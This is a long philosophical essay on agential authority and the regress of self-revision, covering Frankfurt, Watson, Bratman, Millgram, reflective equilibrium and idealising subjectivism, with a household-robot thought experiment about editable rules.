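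Velleman concluded that only a motive the agent cannot stand back from could play the agent's role. Frankfurt instead stopped relying on decisions, which also have a more ordinary weakness. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) points out that a decision may misrepresent the person's will or have no effect on what she does. For example, the student could resolve on Monday to choose by interest, then find on Friday that she has again enrolled for prestige.

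### Satisfaction as a state of the whole will

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt defines *wholeheartedness* as being satisfied with one's will, with no interest in changing it. A wholehearted person can still have conflicting desires, provided she is fully on one side of the conflict. The unwilling addict may wholeheartedly oppose the drug, no matter how often he takes it.

For Frankfurt, a person is satisfied when nothing in her is pressing for a change. Satisfaction is this absence, not another attitude alongside her desires. This deals with Watson's complaint about contenders, because satisfaction adds no new desire that could compete with the others or need endorsement. Of Frankfurt's three answers, only this one changes the kind of thing that ends the series.

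It also means that nobody can end the regress at will. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* counts satisfaction among the states that the social theorist Jon Elster calls "essentially by-products", which people cannot bring about by aiming at them. Falling asleep is a familiar example. The student can examine her reasons and change her habits, but trying to make herself satisfied is a sign that she isn't satisfied.

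In *Freedom as Satisfaction*, Rostbøll describes the result as harmony in a person's entire volitional system. He argues that Frankfurt never settled in his early work whether freedom of the will requires people to be able to avoid having the will they have, or only to be satisfied with it, and that this ambiguity weakens Frankfurt's replies about wantons and the regress. The difference matters for an agent that revises its criteria because, if satisfaction is enough, the agent could be entirely free without being able to revise anything.

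Exhaustion or depression could produce the same lack of pressure for change. Suppose the student, worn out at the end of term, no longer minds that her father's approval governs her choices and has no inclination to change. It would be strange to say that his approval has therefore become her own standard. Frankfurt partly anticipates this problem. He requires that a person's lack of interest in change come from her understanding and evaluation of her own condition, although she doesn't deliberately bring it about. The exhausted student fails this test because her lack of interest comes from tiredness rather than from any appreciation of her motives.

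But this reply again has the student evaluating her will, presumably by some standard, and we can ask what gives that standard its authority. Frankfurt could say that she only has to look at her motives and find no objection to them. That avoids a further standard, but it makes the result depend on how readily she objects. A resigned person might look as carefully as a contented one and also find no objection.

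Manipulation raises a similar problem. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, conditioned from birth to like their lives, might have exactly the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Carron, in *Taking Responsibility for Ourselves*, recounts John Martin Fischer's diagnosis that Frankfurt examines the structure of a person's will at one moment and ignores its history. Frankfurt had accepted much of this in 1971. If someone deliberately turns a man into a willing addict, he wrote, both may be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug, as two people are when each flicks a switch that turns on the same light. This is consistent, but it will not persuade a reader who doubts the conditioned citizen's authority.

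Others doubt that being undivided should be the ideal. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises wholeheartedness for treating ambivalence and conflict as defects of character, and recommends a humbler ideal in which the self is multiple and precarious. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed, on rereading Frankfurt's articles, that their emphasis had shifted over twenty-five years from whether a person owns her desires to an ideal of psychic health. A person can own her desires without meeting that ideal. A woman torn between her work and her children may be less at peace than Frankfurt would like, but both concerns are hers, and she would be right to resent being told that neither is.

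### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Frankfurt also thought that some parts of a person's will stay fixed whether or not she has decided on them. *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, in his 1999 collection of essays, begins with actions that are wholly voluntary although the person has no real alternative to performing them. He calls this kind of constraint *volitional necessity*. One of his examples is a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot bring herself to do it, although she has discovered no flaw in her reasoning.

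The unwilling addict can't stop himself either, but he wants to be free of his craving. The mother doesn't want to overcome her incapacity, because it comes from her love for the child. Frankfurt (2005) describes reason and love generally as sources of both decisive motivation and rigorous constraint. A person discovers the limits of what she can do when she tries to act, rather than choosing what she loves from a neutral position and then accepting the limits that follow.

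The necessity holds only for the time being, so it does not establish an unalterable standard. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* distinguishes what a person's will cannot do now from what it could never come to do. Someone's deepest concerns may be different in ten years, even if she would betray herself by abandoning them today. The regress argument requires the same distinction, between having a top-level standard at each moment and having one permanent standard.

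Volitional necessity also differs from the household robot's read-only memory, which blocks a change whatever the robot prefers. The mother's own concern for her child keeps her incapacity in place, and the incapacity would disappear if she stopped caring. This gives her limit a stronger claim to authority than the robot's.

### Watson's alternative: judging what is worth doing

Watson looks for authority in a person's values instead. In *Free Agency*, he distinguishes wanting something from thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. He doesn't consider the injury even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh.

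In Watson's account, a person's *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. Her *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge what she should do, all things considered. She acts unfreely when her motivational system moves her against that judgement. Her values are roughly the principles and ends she would say make for a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Watson observes that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should win. They then want the matching desire to move them because of how they answered.

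Values have an advantage over higher-order desires here. The squash player can disown his urge and still have it, whereas a person who sincerely repudiates a value no longer holds it. Watson infers that a person can dissociate herself from some of her values only by relying on others she has not disowned. If she gave up all her values at once, she would no longer have any point of view and would lose her identity as an agent.

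A person can therefore revise her evaluative judgements, but only some of them at a time. The student can use her belief that education should last to reject prestige, and next year she might use her concern for her friends to reconsider how much education matters. Watson's argument requires some value to be in place during each revision, but not the same value every time. It provides no rule for choosing which values to use in judging the others, so a person whose values conflict at the deepest level may have no way to decide between them. Watson accepts that such conflicts may be impossible to resolve.

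Values also seem too narrow a basis for a person's freedom. According to another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson later acknowledged that someone may freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, without judging it best. If valuing something just is having a second-order desire for it, as David Lewis held, then Watson's account and Frankfurt's converge, according to the same notes. The *Brave New World* objection also applies equally to Watson's view, as he concedes in his introduction to the anthology, because good conditioning could give the citizens values as easily as desires.

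### A robot that registers no conflict

Suppose the household robot logs every clash between its rules, and the log has been empty for a year. If satisfaction were only the absence of any tendency to change, the robot would be satisfied, but so would a doorstop. Frankfurt requires satisfaction to come from an agent's understanding of its own condition, which excludes both the doorstop and the robot as first built. The robot's log is empty only because no process examines its rule. This robot is a wanton, since it has no preference about whether rising skill should motivate it, even though it can plan in detail how to raise its skills.

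A more promising robot would review itself. Every Sunday it could read its rules and the week's records, estimate how many more requests it would have met under other rules, and begin a revision if the shortfall passed some threshold. If a review leads to no revision, the robot's stability is the result of an examination, and it needs no further standard to approve that result. It is hard to say whether the examination amounts to *understanding*, and Frankfurt's account, which he developed for people, doesn't include a way to find out.

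Even if we grant the robot understanding, its satisfaction depends largely on the threshold. The household makes 13 requests a week, so if an engineer sets the threshold at 100 requests, the robot will always be satisfied. With the same rules and records but a threshold of one request, it may be restless. The threshold determines which shortfalls matter, so it partly functions as a top-level standard, although it isn't one of the robot's preferences. People differ in much the same way, and a placid man may be content with motives that would trouble his sister.

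Watson's account gives another reason not to infer much from the empty log. He notes that God, as traditionally conceived, always acts on his own judgement, while animals always act on appetite and perhaps passion. Neither can experience a split between valuing and wanting, because each has a single source of motivation. A robot whose processor always carries out the highest-ranked action can't experience one either. Its log would be empty whether the ranking expressed the robot's judgement about what was worth doing or only a mechanical appetite for requests.

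### When a satisfied agent should revise

Satisfaction partly settles the question of authority. It explains how the student can stand behind her interest in a subject without first approving an endless series of desires, and why her father's approval lacks that authority while she hates its influence. It does little for justification, since a contented miser is satisfied too. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who complain of missing normative foundations often overlook Frankfurt's aim, which was to explain how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. That is a fair defence of Frankfurt, but an agent choosing between criteria still needs a source of reasons.

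The account is least helpful as a guide to revision. A satisfied agent has no inclination to revise, and on Frankfurt's view she can be satisfied while recognising that she could be better off, so long as that possibility doesn't interest her. A friend's criticism or a bad year may later disturb her satisfaction. Frankfurt can describe what happens then, but he gives no rule for what ought to disturb her or how much.

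Frankfurt's account gives a dissatisfied agent little more help. Suppose the student is torn between choosing courses by interest and choosing them to please her father. She could become wholehearted by ceasing to care what he thinks, or by ceasing to mind that she cares. Volitional necessity might rule out one of these, if she found that she could not bring herself to disappoint him. Otherwise, either change would make her equally wholehearted. She could even toss a coin. If she later looked honestly at the resulting motives and felt no wish to change them, she would be as wholehearted as if she had chosen them for a reason.

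## Bratman: policies about what to treat as a reason

Suppose the student decides that from now on she won't treat her father's approval as a reason when she picks courses. She may go on wanting it for years, but she has settled how to deal with that desire. Michael Bratman thinks decisions like this are a better guide to where a person stands than her higher-order desires are. His account keeps Frankfurt's two levels and puts a kind of plan at the upper one.

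### Plans and the demands they make

In Bratman's planning theory, to intend something is to have a plan for it, and most plans are partial. A woman who decides in March to visit her sister in August has settled that she is going, but not how. She now has to decide whether to take the train or drive, and she can rule out anything that clashes with the visit, such as a work trip in the same week. Bratman first defended planning by arguing that people have limited time and attention. In a review of Bratman's 2018 collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for two hours and so doesn't need to think about the cinema or the gym.

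Three norms apply to plans. *Consistency* requires that a person be able to carry out all her plans together, given what she believes. *Means-end coherence* requires her to intend the steps she believes are necessary. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero describes his son breaking this norm when he intends to go on a bike ride and knows he won't go unless he does his chores, but doesn't intend to do them. *Stability* requires her to have a special reason to reconsider a plan.

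These norms don't apply to desires. Bratman (2016) remarks in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* that people commonly want things they can't have together, or want an end without wanting the means. The student can want both her father's approval and her independence without making a mistake, but she can't sensibly plan to take two courses that meet at the same hour.

### A policy about anger

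A policy is a plan for a kind of situation, such as wearing a seat belt whenever one drives. A *self-governing policy* is a policy about which considerations to treat as reasons when deliberating, and how much weight to give each.

Suppose the manager of a hospital ward must decide whether Tom works the night shift on New Year's Eve. Tom insulted her yesterday and she is still furious. She adds up the considerations and gives him the shift if the total is positive. Last year, after a decision she was ashamed of, she adopted a policy of giving her anger no weight at work.

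| Consideration | Weight without the policy | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tom has the most experience of nights | +2 | +2 |
| Tom worked the last public holiday | −3 | −3 |
| It would serve him right | +4 | 0 |
| Total | +3 | −1 |

Under the policy, Tom gets the night off. The manager may be as angry as before, and she has not tried to calm down.

Self-governing policies don't have to use numbers. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) imagines a recruitment committee that decides to give a candidate's research area great weight, to use affirmative action only as a tie-breaker, and to ignore rank. In the regress argument, policies like these count as standards because they settle which criteria a person uses. For example, the student's policy favours choosing by interest over choosing by what would please her father.

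### From organising a life to speaking for the person

Bratman accepts Watson's complaint that a higher-order desire is just one more desire competing with the others. He also refuses to explain self-government by positing a self that is separate from a person's attitudes and controls them. He concludes that any attitude with agential authority must have it because of its role in the person's psychology.

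1. Self-governing policies organise a person's thought and action over long periods.
2. In doing so, they help to maintain the psychological ties that make her the same person over time.
3. So when such a policy guides her thinking, and she is satisfied with it, she is the one guiding her thinking.

The first step draws on Bratman's picture of human agents in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000). People reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who begin projects and later finish them. The ward manager's policy affects the rota in January and again in June, when she is following through on a decision she made the year before.

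The second step relies on John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person as her earlier self. Later Lockeans add other psychological ties, including intentions. A belief can also last for fifty years, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2007 collection *Structures of Agency*, Bratman holds that intentions matter more because part of their function is to refer across time. When the manager adopted her policy, she was deciding what she would do later, and when she applies it she is carrying out her own earlier decision. A memory likewise refers back to the person who had the experience. A belief that Paris is in France, however, could serve its function without referring to anyone's past or future self.

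A self-governing policy plays this role more fully than a plan for next Tuesday, because it controls how a person makes many of her other plans. Bratman concludes that it has the best claim to speak for her. Its authority comes from its role, so she doesn't need to endorse it from a higher level, and the series of endorsements can end there.

Bratman adapts the condition of satisfaction from Frankfurt. A person is satisfied with a policy if none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with it. For Bratman, this is a further condition on a policy that already has a claim to authority. That helps with the exhausted student who no longer minds her father's influence, because tiredness may remove her objections but doesn't give her a policy that has organised her choices for years.

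Bratman's account also lets people commit themselves when their judgement doesn't settle what is best. He often discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks that neither choice is better and that they aren't equally good. He can still settle his position by adopting a policy of giving his mother's needs more weight. A review of *Structures of Agency* finds such policies harder to accept when the person's judgement does settle what is best. A father may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than his own child's, yet have a policy of favouring his own child. The review asks why that policy isn't irrational. Bratman has explained what makes the policy the father's own, which is different from explaining what justifies it.

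### Policies that cover themselves

If the manager's policy needed a second policy to support it when she is tempted to make an exception, the regress would start again. Bratman instead allows policies to be *reflexive*, meaning that they support their own operation. The manager's policy could be to give her anger no weight and to keep to this very policy in doing so. Millgram compares this to a department that requires a consensus for procedural decisions and has a consensus in favour of that rule.

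A reflexive policy could also cover its own review. Suppose Tom insults the manager again in June and she wonders whether to drop the policy. Dropping it appeals to her largely because she is angry, but if the policy covers this question too, she must leave her anger out. The policy then helps guide its own revision, so anyone who allows this has to reject Order, the claim that no standard guides its own revision. That seems a small concession here, since the policy removes one consideration from the review and the manager decides based on the others.

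But reflexivity alone gives a policy no authority, just as the miser's rule is no better for passing its own test. A policy of ignoring all criticism, including criticism of that policy, would support itself just as firmly as the manager's policy does. Bratman needs the argument from organisation over time to explain why either policy represents its holder's own standpoint.

Bratman's first proposal, that a person endorses a desire if she has a policy of treating it as a reason, also faces a charge of circularity. *Treating* something as a reason sounds like an act of the person herself, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes an act hers in this strong sense. Bratman takes up this charge in "Hierarchy, Circularity, and Double Reduction".

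He answers by describing the treatment as a process that can go on without the person's endorsement. A desire works in this way when it moves someone through reasoning that takes the desired thing as a justifying end. The furious manager might catch herself thinking that Tom deserves to suffer, that the night shift would make him suffer, and that he should therefore get it. She can get most of the way to a decision by this reasoning even though she disowns it. Bratman can therefore describe the process without mentioning endorsement, and then explain endorsing a desire as having a suitable policy in favour of the process. A critic may doubt that anyone can reason from an end as justified without already treating it as a reason, but the manager's unfinished reasoning suggests that people can, at least for a while.

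The revised description also helps with a problem about revenge. Bratman claims that a policy against treating one's desire for revenge as a reason excludes two lines of thought, one starting from "I want revenge" and the other from "Revenge is a justifying consideration". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the second never mentions the desire, so a policy about the desire seems not to apply to it. The policy applies to both if it covers any reasoning through which the desire sets revenge as an end. The manager still has to notice what she is doing, which may be difficult if her anger leads her to see the night shift as a useful lesson for Tom.

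### What guides the revision of a policy

Bratman thinks people can change their self-governing policies, and he denies that these policies form an irrevocable foundation for all other practical reasoning. So what guides a person who changes one?

Sometimes a broader plan stays in place while a person revises a narrower one. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, considers a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law while keeping his plan to get a law degree. If he has learned something that gives him conclusive reason to switch, staying with criminal law would be mere stubbornness. A person can also use some of her policies to judge another. The ward manager might drop her policy about anger because she has a policy of standing up for junior staff and finds that she does this badly when she ignores how angry their treatment makes her. Millgram compares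 this kind of revision to Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time. Over the years, the manager could replace every policy she has.

Bratman's early work described another influence, a person's disposition to reconsider plans. Some people reconsider a plan at the first difficulty, while others keep to it until it has plainly failed. Bratman thought we could assess such a disposition, roughly, by whether it leads to good results on average. The disposition resembles the threshold in the robot's Sunday review, since it affects which policies survive without being a policy itself.

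In each case, the broader plan, the other policies or the disposition stays in place while the person makes the revision. As with Watson's values, what stays in place can differ from one revision to the next.

### An interest in governing oneself over time

The early defence of planning has a gap that also affects policies. Stable plans may generally help people with limited minds, but the manager might see that breaking her policy on a particular occasion would do more good. If she keeps to it anyway, she seems to be worshipping the policy. Other critics think the norms of planning reflect only a preference for a tidy mind.

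In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) replies that the norms track conditions of self-government. If the manager intends to give Tom the night off and also intends to make him work it, there is no clear answer to where she stands. If she changes her plans every hour, she may govern herself at each moment without governing herself over time. Sartre's young man would be in this position if he decided to stay with his mother, then switched to the Free French without changing his view of the two options. Bratman compares self-government over time to acting with other people. Someone who decides how to answer questions at tonight's job interview relies on her later self to fill in the details and follow through, and her later self builds on what she has already worked out.

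Willpower is harder to fit into Bratman's account. Suppose a man resolves in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party. He knows that at the party he will judge that drinking more is better, and that he will regret it the next day if he does. If he keeps his resolution, he acts against his judgement at the time, and if he breaks it, he loses the connection between his plan and his action, so either way he seems to fall short of governing himself.

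Bratman's solution is to add an end, the man's own self-government over time. At the party, this end counts in favour of the morning's resolution. If it matters enough to him, it changes what his standpoint as a whole supports, and his judgement about the second glass can change with it. He can then stop at one glass without acting against himself.

This end doesn't support keeping every resolution. In Gregory Kavka's toxin case, someone gets a large reward for forming the intention to drink a nasty toxin later, whether or not he then drinks it. Drinking it would fit his earlier intention, but Bratman points out that the person would regret it afterwards. The partygoer, by contrast, would regret giving in. Because a plan usually extends to how the person will look back on it, the end supports keeping the partygoer's resolution but not drinking the toxin.

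In some respects, this interest in self-government looks like a new top-level standard. A person could keep it while replacing all her particular policies, and it gives her something to consider in each replacement. It is also reflexive, since it favours choices that fit a standpoint that includes it. Bratman calls his proposal about its place in planning the "keystone claim".

But the interest is only one element in a person's standpoint, and Bratman says that her other ends can outweigh it. When they do, she may decisively reject an earlier plan and still govern herself at that moment. The interest also regulates how she changes her policies more than which ones she adopts. The student who wants to govern her own life could do so by choosing courses for their intellectual interest, for money or for the good of others, so she will need some other standard to compare these.

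Bratman argues that someone with the capacities for planning and for self-government over time is under rational pressure to have self-government over time as an end. He doesn't claim that every agent must have this end, and he explicitly avoids appealing to an aim that belongs to agency as such. Suppose a person asks whether to give the end up. If she decides by her other concerns, those concerns are her top-level standard on that occasion. If she decides by how well giving it up would serve her self-government, she is using the end to judge itself, which proves little, as we have already seen.

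Millgram doubts that the interest in self-government is common. Many people long to be swept away by passion, and many have children or take jobs that put them at an employer's mercy. He also gives the example of a battalion commander who carries out other people's orders. If the commander intends an end and neglects the means, he makes the same mistake as a person who runs her own life, so the explanation should be the same for both. Bratman could answer that the commander still has practical reasons for being a coherent planner, but this brings back the worry about particular occasions that the interest was meant to remove.

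Brunero argues that Bratman's defence yields both too few reasons and too many. Some people with incoherent intentions still have a place where they stand, so self-government gives them no reason to become coherent. Ambivalent people often lack such a place, so they would have a strong reason to stop being ambivalent, although there may be nothing wrong with them. Brunero's example is Sally, who is torn between a career in philosophy and a better-paid job that would let her give more to charity. Bratman might reply that by planning to become a philosopher, Sally can have a place where she stands even while her feelings remain mixed. This is plausible once she has decided, but it helps less with the period before, when hesitating may be most reasonable.

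### Estrangement and the Authority Problem

The ward manager might come to feel estranged from her policy. Suppose her parents taught her as a girl that anger was shameful, and she has never since treated her anger as a reason for acting. Colleagues have learned that they can treat her badly. The policy has organised her life for thirty years, and one day she experiences it as something that was done to her.

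This is a case of what critics of hierarchical theories call the *Authority Problem*. If an attitude represents where a person stands only when she identifies with it, she needs a further attitude endorsing her policy, and the regress resumes. If an attitude can represent where she stands without her identifying with it, we need to know why her anger couldn't.

Bratman takes the second option. He distinguishes the policy from the anger by its role in organising her life over time. He can also say that a seriously estranged manager is no longer satisfied with her policy, because she has probably begun to form another one of taking her own mistreatment seriously. But she may not have formed one yet, and may feel only a dull sense that the old policy isn't hers. Bratman would then have to say that the old policy represents where she stands until she does something about it, and many people in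 her position would disagree.

Bratman's account depends heavily on the inference from "this policy holds me together" to "this policy speaks for me". Millgram calls this inference Bratman's Master Move and says that Bratman never properly argues for it. A cover holds a book together, but its words are not necessarily what the book says, and the police may hold a state together without being entitled to speak for it. Millgram also describes a man who spends his summers inventing policies for how he would give away a fortune. The policies last for years, nothing in him opposes them, and he would probably act on them from inertia if he somehow became rich, but they are still daydreams.

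Bratman has a partial answer to the daydreamer example, because the daydreamer's policies organise almost nothing he does, and persistence alone was never supposed to give a policy authority. The police example is harder for him, because the police do keep the state in order. A policy that a person adopted out of fear could likewise organise her life, and his argument from organisation would imply that it has authority.

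Childhood is also a problem for Bratman's account. Millgram points out that children copy policies from parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect these policies to agree. Satisfaction requires a person to have no conflicting policies, so the child must resolve any conflicts. If she has to do this herself, she needs authority before she has any policy that could supply it. One might reply that the sorting starts as something that happens to her and gradually becomes something she does, but we can't tell from Bratman's conditions when this change occurs.

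### When every policy is wrong

Millgram's main criticism concerns people whose policies all fail at once. He imagines a Jewish professor of philosophy in 1930s Germany, whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of decisions about his career. The professor then loses his post. His supervisor tells him that times will improve, and the rumours concern what is happening to people arrested and "resettled". The professor ought to drop his policies and leave the country, but Millgram stipulates that none of those policies directs him to do so.

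If he leaves, we would say that he is thinking for himself. But if a decision is fully his own only when his self-governing policies guide it, his decision to leave is not fully his own. Millgram thinks that theories of this kind cannot explain how a person could discover that she was wrong "all the way down", including about what would be a good reason to change her mind, and then act on that discovery in a way that is her own.

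Millgram argues against giving the professor a more general policy, such as stopping to think in an emergency. Even if each situation has a policy that suits it, there may be no single policy that suits them all. People can't think in advance about what they can't anticipate, and a policy that nobody has thought through is a poor guide. He adds that nobody could understand a policy covering every occupation, because each has its own vocabulary.

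Bratman calls Millgram's paper a deep challenge. He has some protection, since he offers his theory as only one possible way for agents to govern themselves. He also grants, following Sartre, that an old project sometimes collapses in the light of a new one. But neither point explains the kind of revision we most want to understand, in which a person replaces the standards she would normally use to judge a replacement.

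Millgram himself suggests that people respond to signals such as boredom, frustration and disappointment, which can show that things are going badly in ways no policy covered. He admits that he doesn't have a full theory of this. Such signals would not end the regress of revision by themselves, either. A person who finds her work boring and looks for another career is disposed to treat boredom as a sign that something is wrong, and that disposition functions partly as a standard.

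An ordinary desire may also guide the professor's revision. He presumably wants to live, and leaving serves that desire better than staying. On this reading, Millgram has not found a revision made without any standard, but he has found a problem with Bratman's account of authority, since a desire that no policy backs seems to represent the professor better than all his policies do.

### A robot with a file of standing rules

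Suppose the household robot keeps a file of rules that it can edit, and one of them reads: "Give no weight to how loudly anyone makes a request." This rule resembles the ward manager's policy about anger. Millgram likens a policy to a conditional instruction in a program, which sets off an action when its trigger occurs. The table shows how far the rule would meet Bratman's conditions if the robot only stored it.

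| Condition | The stored rule alone |
|---|---|
| It assigns weights to considerations | Meets the condition |
| It covers its own operation | Meets it if an engineer adds a clause |
| No other policy conflicts with it | Meets it trivially if the file has one line |
| It controls deliberation | Fails, because the program may never read the file |
| Reopening it takes a special reason | Fails if any process can overwrite the file |
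| Conflicts and missing means prompt a repair | Fails, because incompatible lines can sit in the file for years |
| It ties earlier activity to later activity | Fails if the robot starts afresh every night |

The failures all concern how the robot uses the rule. An engineer could add a planner that carries unfinished plans from one night to the next, detects conflicts between plans, and reconsiders a rule only on certain grounds. The robot would then load the lower rack on Tuesday because on Monday it had planned to load the upper rack first. With this planner, its rules would do much of what policies do in a human life.

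Two of Bratman's conditions would still be hard to check. A person must not hold a policy merely because having it is expedient, as she might if someone paid her to adopt it. An engineer reading the robot's file could not tell whether the robot keeps a rule for the rule's own sake or because its owner would otherwise switch it off. Bratman's later theory also calls for an interest in self-government over time. The engineer could write "value governing yourself" in the file, but that line would be only a label unless it affected which plans the robot kept and which it gave up.

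The new planner raises the question of revision again, because its routine for detecting clashes and its grounds for reopening a rule now determine which rules survive. If the engineer puts both in read-only memory, the robot has a standard it cannot change, even though it can edit every line in its file. If the robot can edit them too, the rule about loud requests gives it no basis for choosing their replacements.

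## Coherence among standards, and aims built into agency

The student can use her friends' advice to question how she picks courses, and next year she can use what she learned in them to question her friends' advice. Neither standard ranks above the other. Frankfurt and Bratman each looked for an attitude that could settle where a person stands. Some philosophers think that a person's standards can instead support each other. Others accept that there is a highest standard but deny that anyone chooses it, because it comes with being an agent.

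### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Neurath's ship, which Millgram used to describe how people revise their policies, is the usual picture of mutual support. Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, was writing about beliefs. His sailors can never bring the ship into dry dock, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. They can later stand on the new planks to replace the old ones, but they can't take up all the planks at once.

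For standards, this means giving up Order, because the student's standard for taking advice helps guide its own revision through her rule for courses. But she can keep Openness, because she can review any of her standards using the others.

The best-known method of this kind is *reflective equilibrium*, which the political philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases. When they conflict, she adjusts whichever she is less willing to keep, so neither always takes priority. For example, the student believes that she should choose courses purely by interest, but also that she was right to take a dull statistics course because her research needed it. She could decide that taking the course was a mistake, or amend the principle to cover whatever serves her interests in the long run. She reaches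 equilibrium when her principles and judgements fit together and she has no reason to adjust either.

Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, used mutual support to explain agential authority. She reserves the word "preference" for a higher-order desire that a person formed in trying to work out what is good. A person's character consists of her preferences and the claims she accepts as true. Roughly, a preference has authority if it coheres with the rest of her character, so that she can defend it against whatever competes with it. If someone tells the student that interest is a luxury, she can answer by citing what she believes about education and what she wants from her life. She could say little to defend her wish to please her father. Ekstrom also argues that preferences supported in this way tend to last, and that people are comfortable acknowledging them as their own.

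Ekstrom also uses coherence to distinguish free acts from random events. She needs this distinction because she holds, in her dissertation, *Freedom, Coherence, and the Self* (1993), that people act freely only if determinism is false. An act that comes from a well-supported preference is not a random event in the person's life, even if nothing determined it in advance.

Coherence is an appealing source of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the value of autonomy to the value of self-integration, since most of us don't want to be at war with ourselves. Relying on coherence also avoids singling out one attitude as the real self, which Whittingham criticises the dominant theories for doing in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*. If coherence is enough, an agent is a revisable whole in which no standard has a privileged position.

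### Two places to come to rest

Suppose the student has three standards, and each can take one of two forms.

| Standard | Scholar's form | Careerist's form |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing courses | By interest | By prestige |
| Taking advice | From people who love their subject | From people who have risen in their profession |
| Judging a past year | By what she still remembers | By the honours she won |

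She reviews one standard at a time and changes it only if both of the others count against it.

In September she chooses courses by interest and judges past years by what she remembers, but she takes advice from people who have risen in their profession. They keep steering her towards courses that bore her and she soon forgets. Their advice fails both of her other standards, so she starts listening to people who love their subject. All three standards now have the scholar's form, and further reviews won't change any of them.

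Now suppose she had started out choosing courses by prestige, with the other two standards as before. This time, her way of judging past years conflicts with the rest. It rates years poorly even when she did everything right by her other standards, so she starts counting honours instead. She ends up with the careerist's form of all three standards.

There are eight possible starting points. In two of them the three standards already agree, and in the other six one standard disagrees with the other two, so she changes that one and stops. She always ends with the set that most of her standards belonged to at the start, which is the scholar's in four cases and the careerist's in the other four. A difference in a single standard at the start can therefore determine all three at the end.

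Each end state is also hard to leave. If a persuasive uncle gets the scholar to take careerist advice, her other two standards will lead her to drop it. She would adopt the careerist's set only if something changed two of her standards before she had reviewed either, and no revision of the kind described can do that. Gradual revision can't turn one set into the other in this example because some of the sets in between are unstable, whereas Neurath's image suggests that a patient crew could turn their ship into any other ship.

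Both end states pass their own tests equally well. Real people are rarely this stuck, because they have many more than three standards and new experiences keep disturbing those standards. But adding more standards doesn't guarantee a single coherent arrangement, and when there are several, coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### The rule for fitting standards together

When the student reviews her standards, her rule is to change a standard if both of the others oppose it. This rule isn't one of her three standards, and it matters a great deal. Suppose she gives her way of judging past years two votes, because it rests on the most experience, and starts again from prestige, professional advice and memory.

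If she reviews her choice of courses first, the professionals' advice counts as one vote for prestige, and her memories count as two votes for interest. She switches to interest, then changes her advisers and becomes a scholar. If she reviews her way of judging years first, both of the other standards count against it, so she switches to honours and remains a careerist. The new rule therefore makes the result depend on the order in which she reviews her standards, whereas under the old rule she became a careerist in either order from the same starting point.

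So coherence needs a standard for what counts as fitting together and what should give way when things don't fit. If the student can't revise that standard, she has a top-level standard after all. If she can, we need to know what guides the revision, and using the standard to approve itself would prove as little as the miser's test of his own rule.

A coherentist might answer that the rule is only a disposition, like the disposition to draw conclusions that Carroll's Tortoise lacked. The student finds some combinations of standards harder to live with than others, without consulting a rule about votes. This is probably accurate, but someone who found different combinations hard to live with would end up with different standards. The coherentist's claim that no member of the whole is privileged is true of the standards the student could list, but more doubtful for whatever selects among them.

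### Asking a better-informed self

The student might hope to decide between the two sets by asking what she would value if she knew more and thought more clearly. *Idealising subjectivism* is the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. The view works well for simple mistakes. If she had enrolled on a course to hear a famous lecturer who had already retired, a better-informed version of her would withdraw. But her existing standards are enough to explain this error because it is about means, unlike the choice between interest and prestige.

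One proposal is to give the idealised student all the relevant facts. She would then know how each life would go and feel, but she would still have to decide how much each of those things mattered. What she came to value might also depend on the order in which she learned the facts. If she read the letters of a great scholar before spending a summer at a bank, she might find the bank empty, whereas if she worked at the bank first, she might find the letters self-indulgent. The order would not matter to a mind that could hold all the facts at once, but such a mind would be so unlike hers that she could reasonably wonder why its tastes should count for her.

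Another proposal is to idealise her in whatever way she now thinks best. But she may be as torn about this as she is about her courses. The proposal would also put her present opinions about method beyond correction, whereas people treat such opinions as open to correction. If her favourite way of thinking things through led her to conclude that she should abandon her friends, she would start to doubt that way of thinking.

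She could ask instead which method she would endorse after being idealised, but she already needs a method of idealising to answer this. The test is also too easy to pass, since she would probably be grateful afterwards for the process whether it had turned her into a careerist or a scholar.

The Cambridge philosopher Alex Horne discusses this as an *underdetermination problem*. He considers two ways of settling which ideal self has authority, one democratic and the other modelled on trusteeship. He concludes that a person's actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to grant authority to, and argues that some reflective people already deliberate in roughly this way.

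If Horne is right, the problem of guidance returns in the choice of an ideal self. A student who chooses by some standard is using it as her top-level standard in that choice. If she chooses by no standard, all her later revisions depend on an unguided step. Existentialists would say that such a choice creates a standard instead of conforming to one, and that this is what it means to take responsibility for oneself. Committing oneself to a way of life does seem to differ from tossing a coin, since the person who commits isn't indifferent to the result. But nobody has given a clear account of what makes the commitment better guided than a coin toss.

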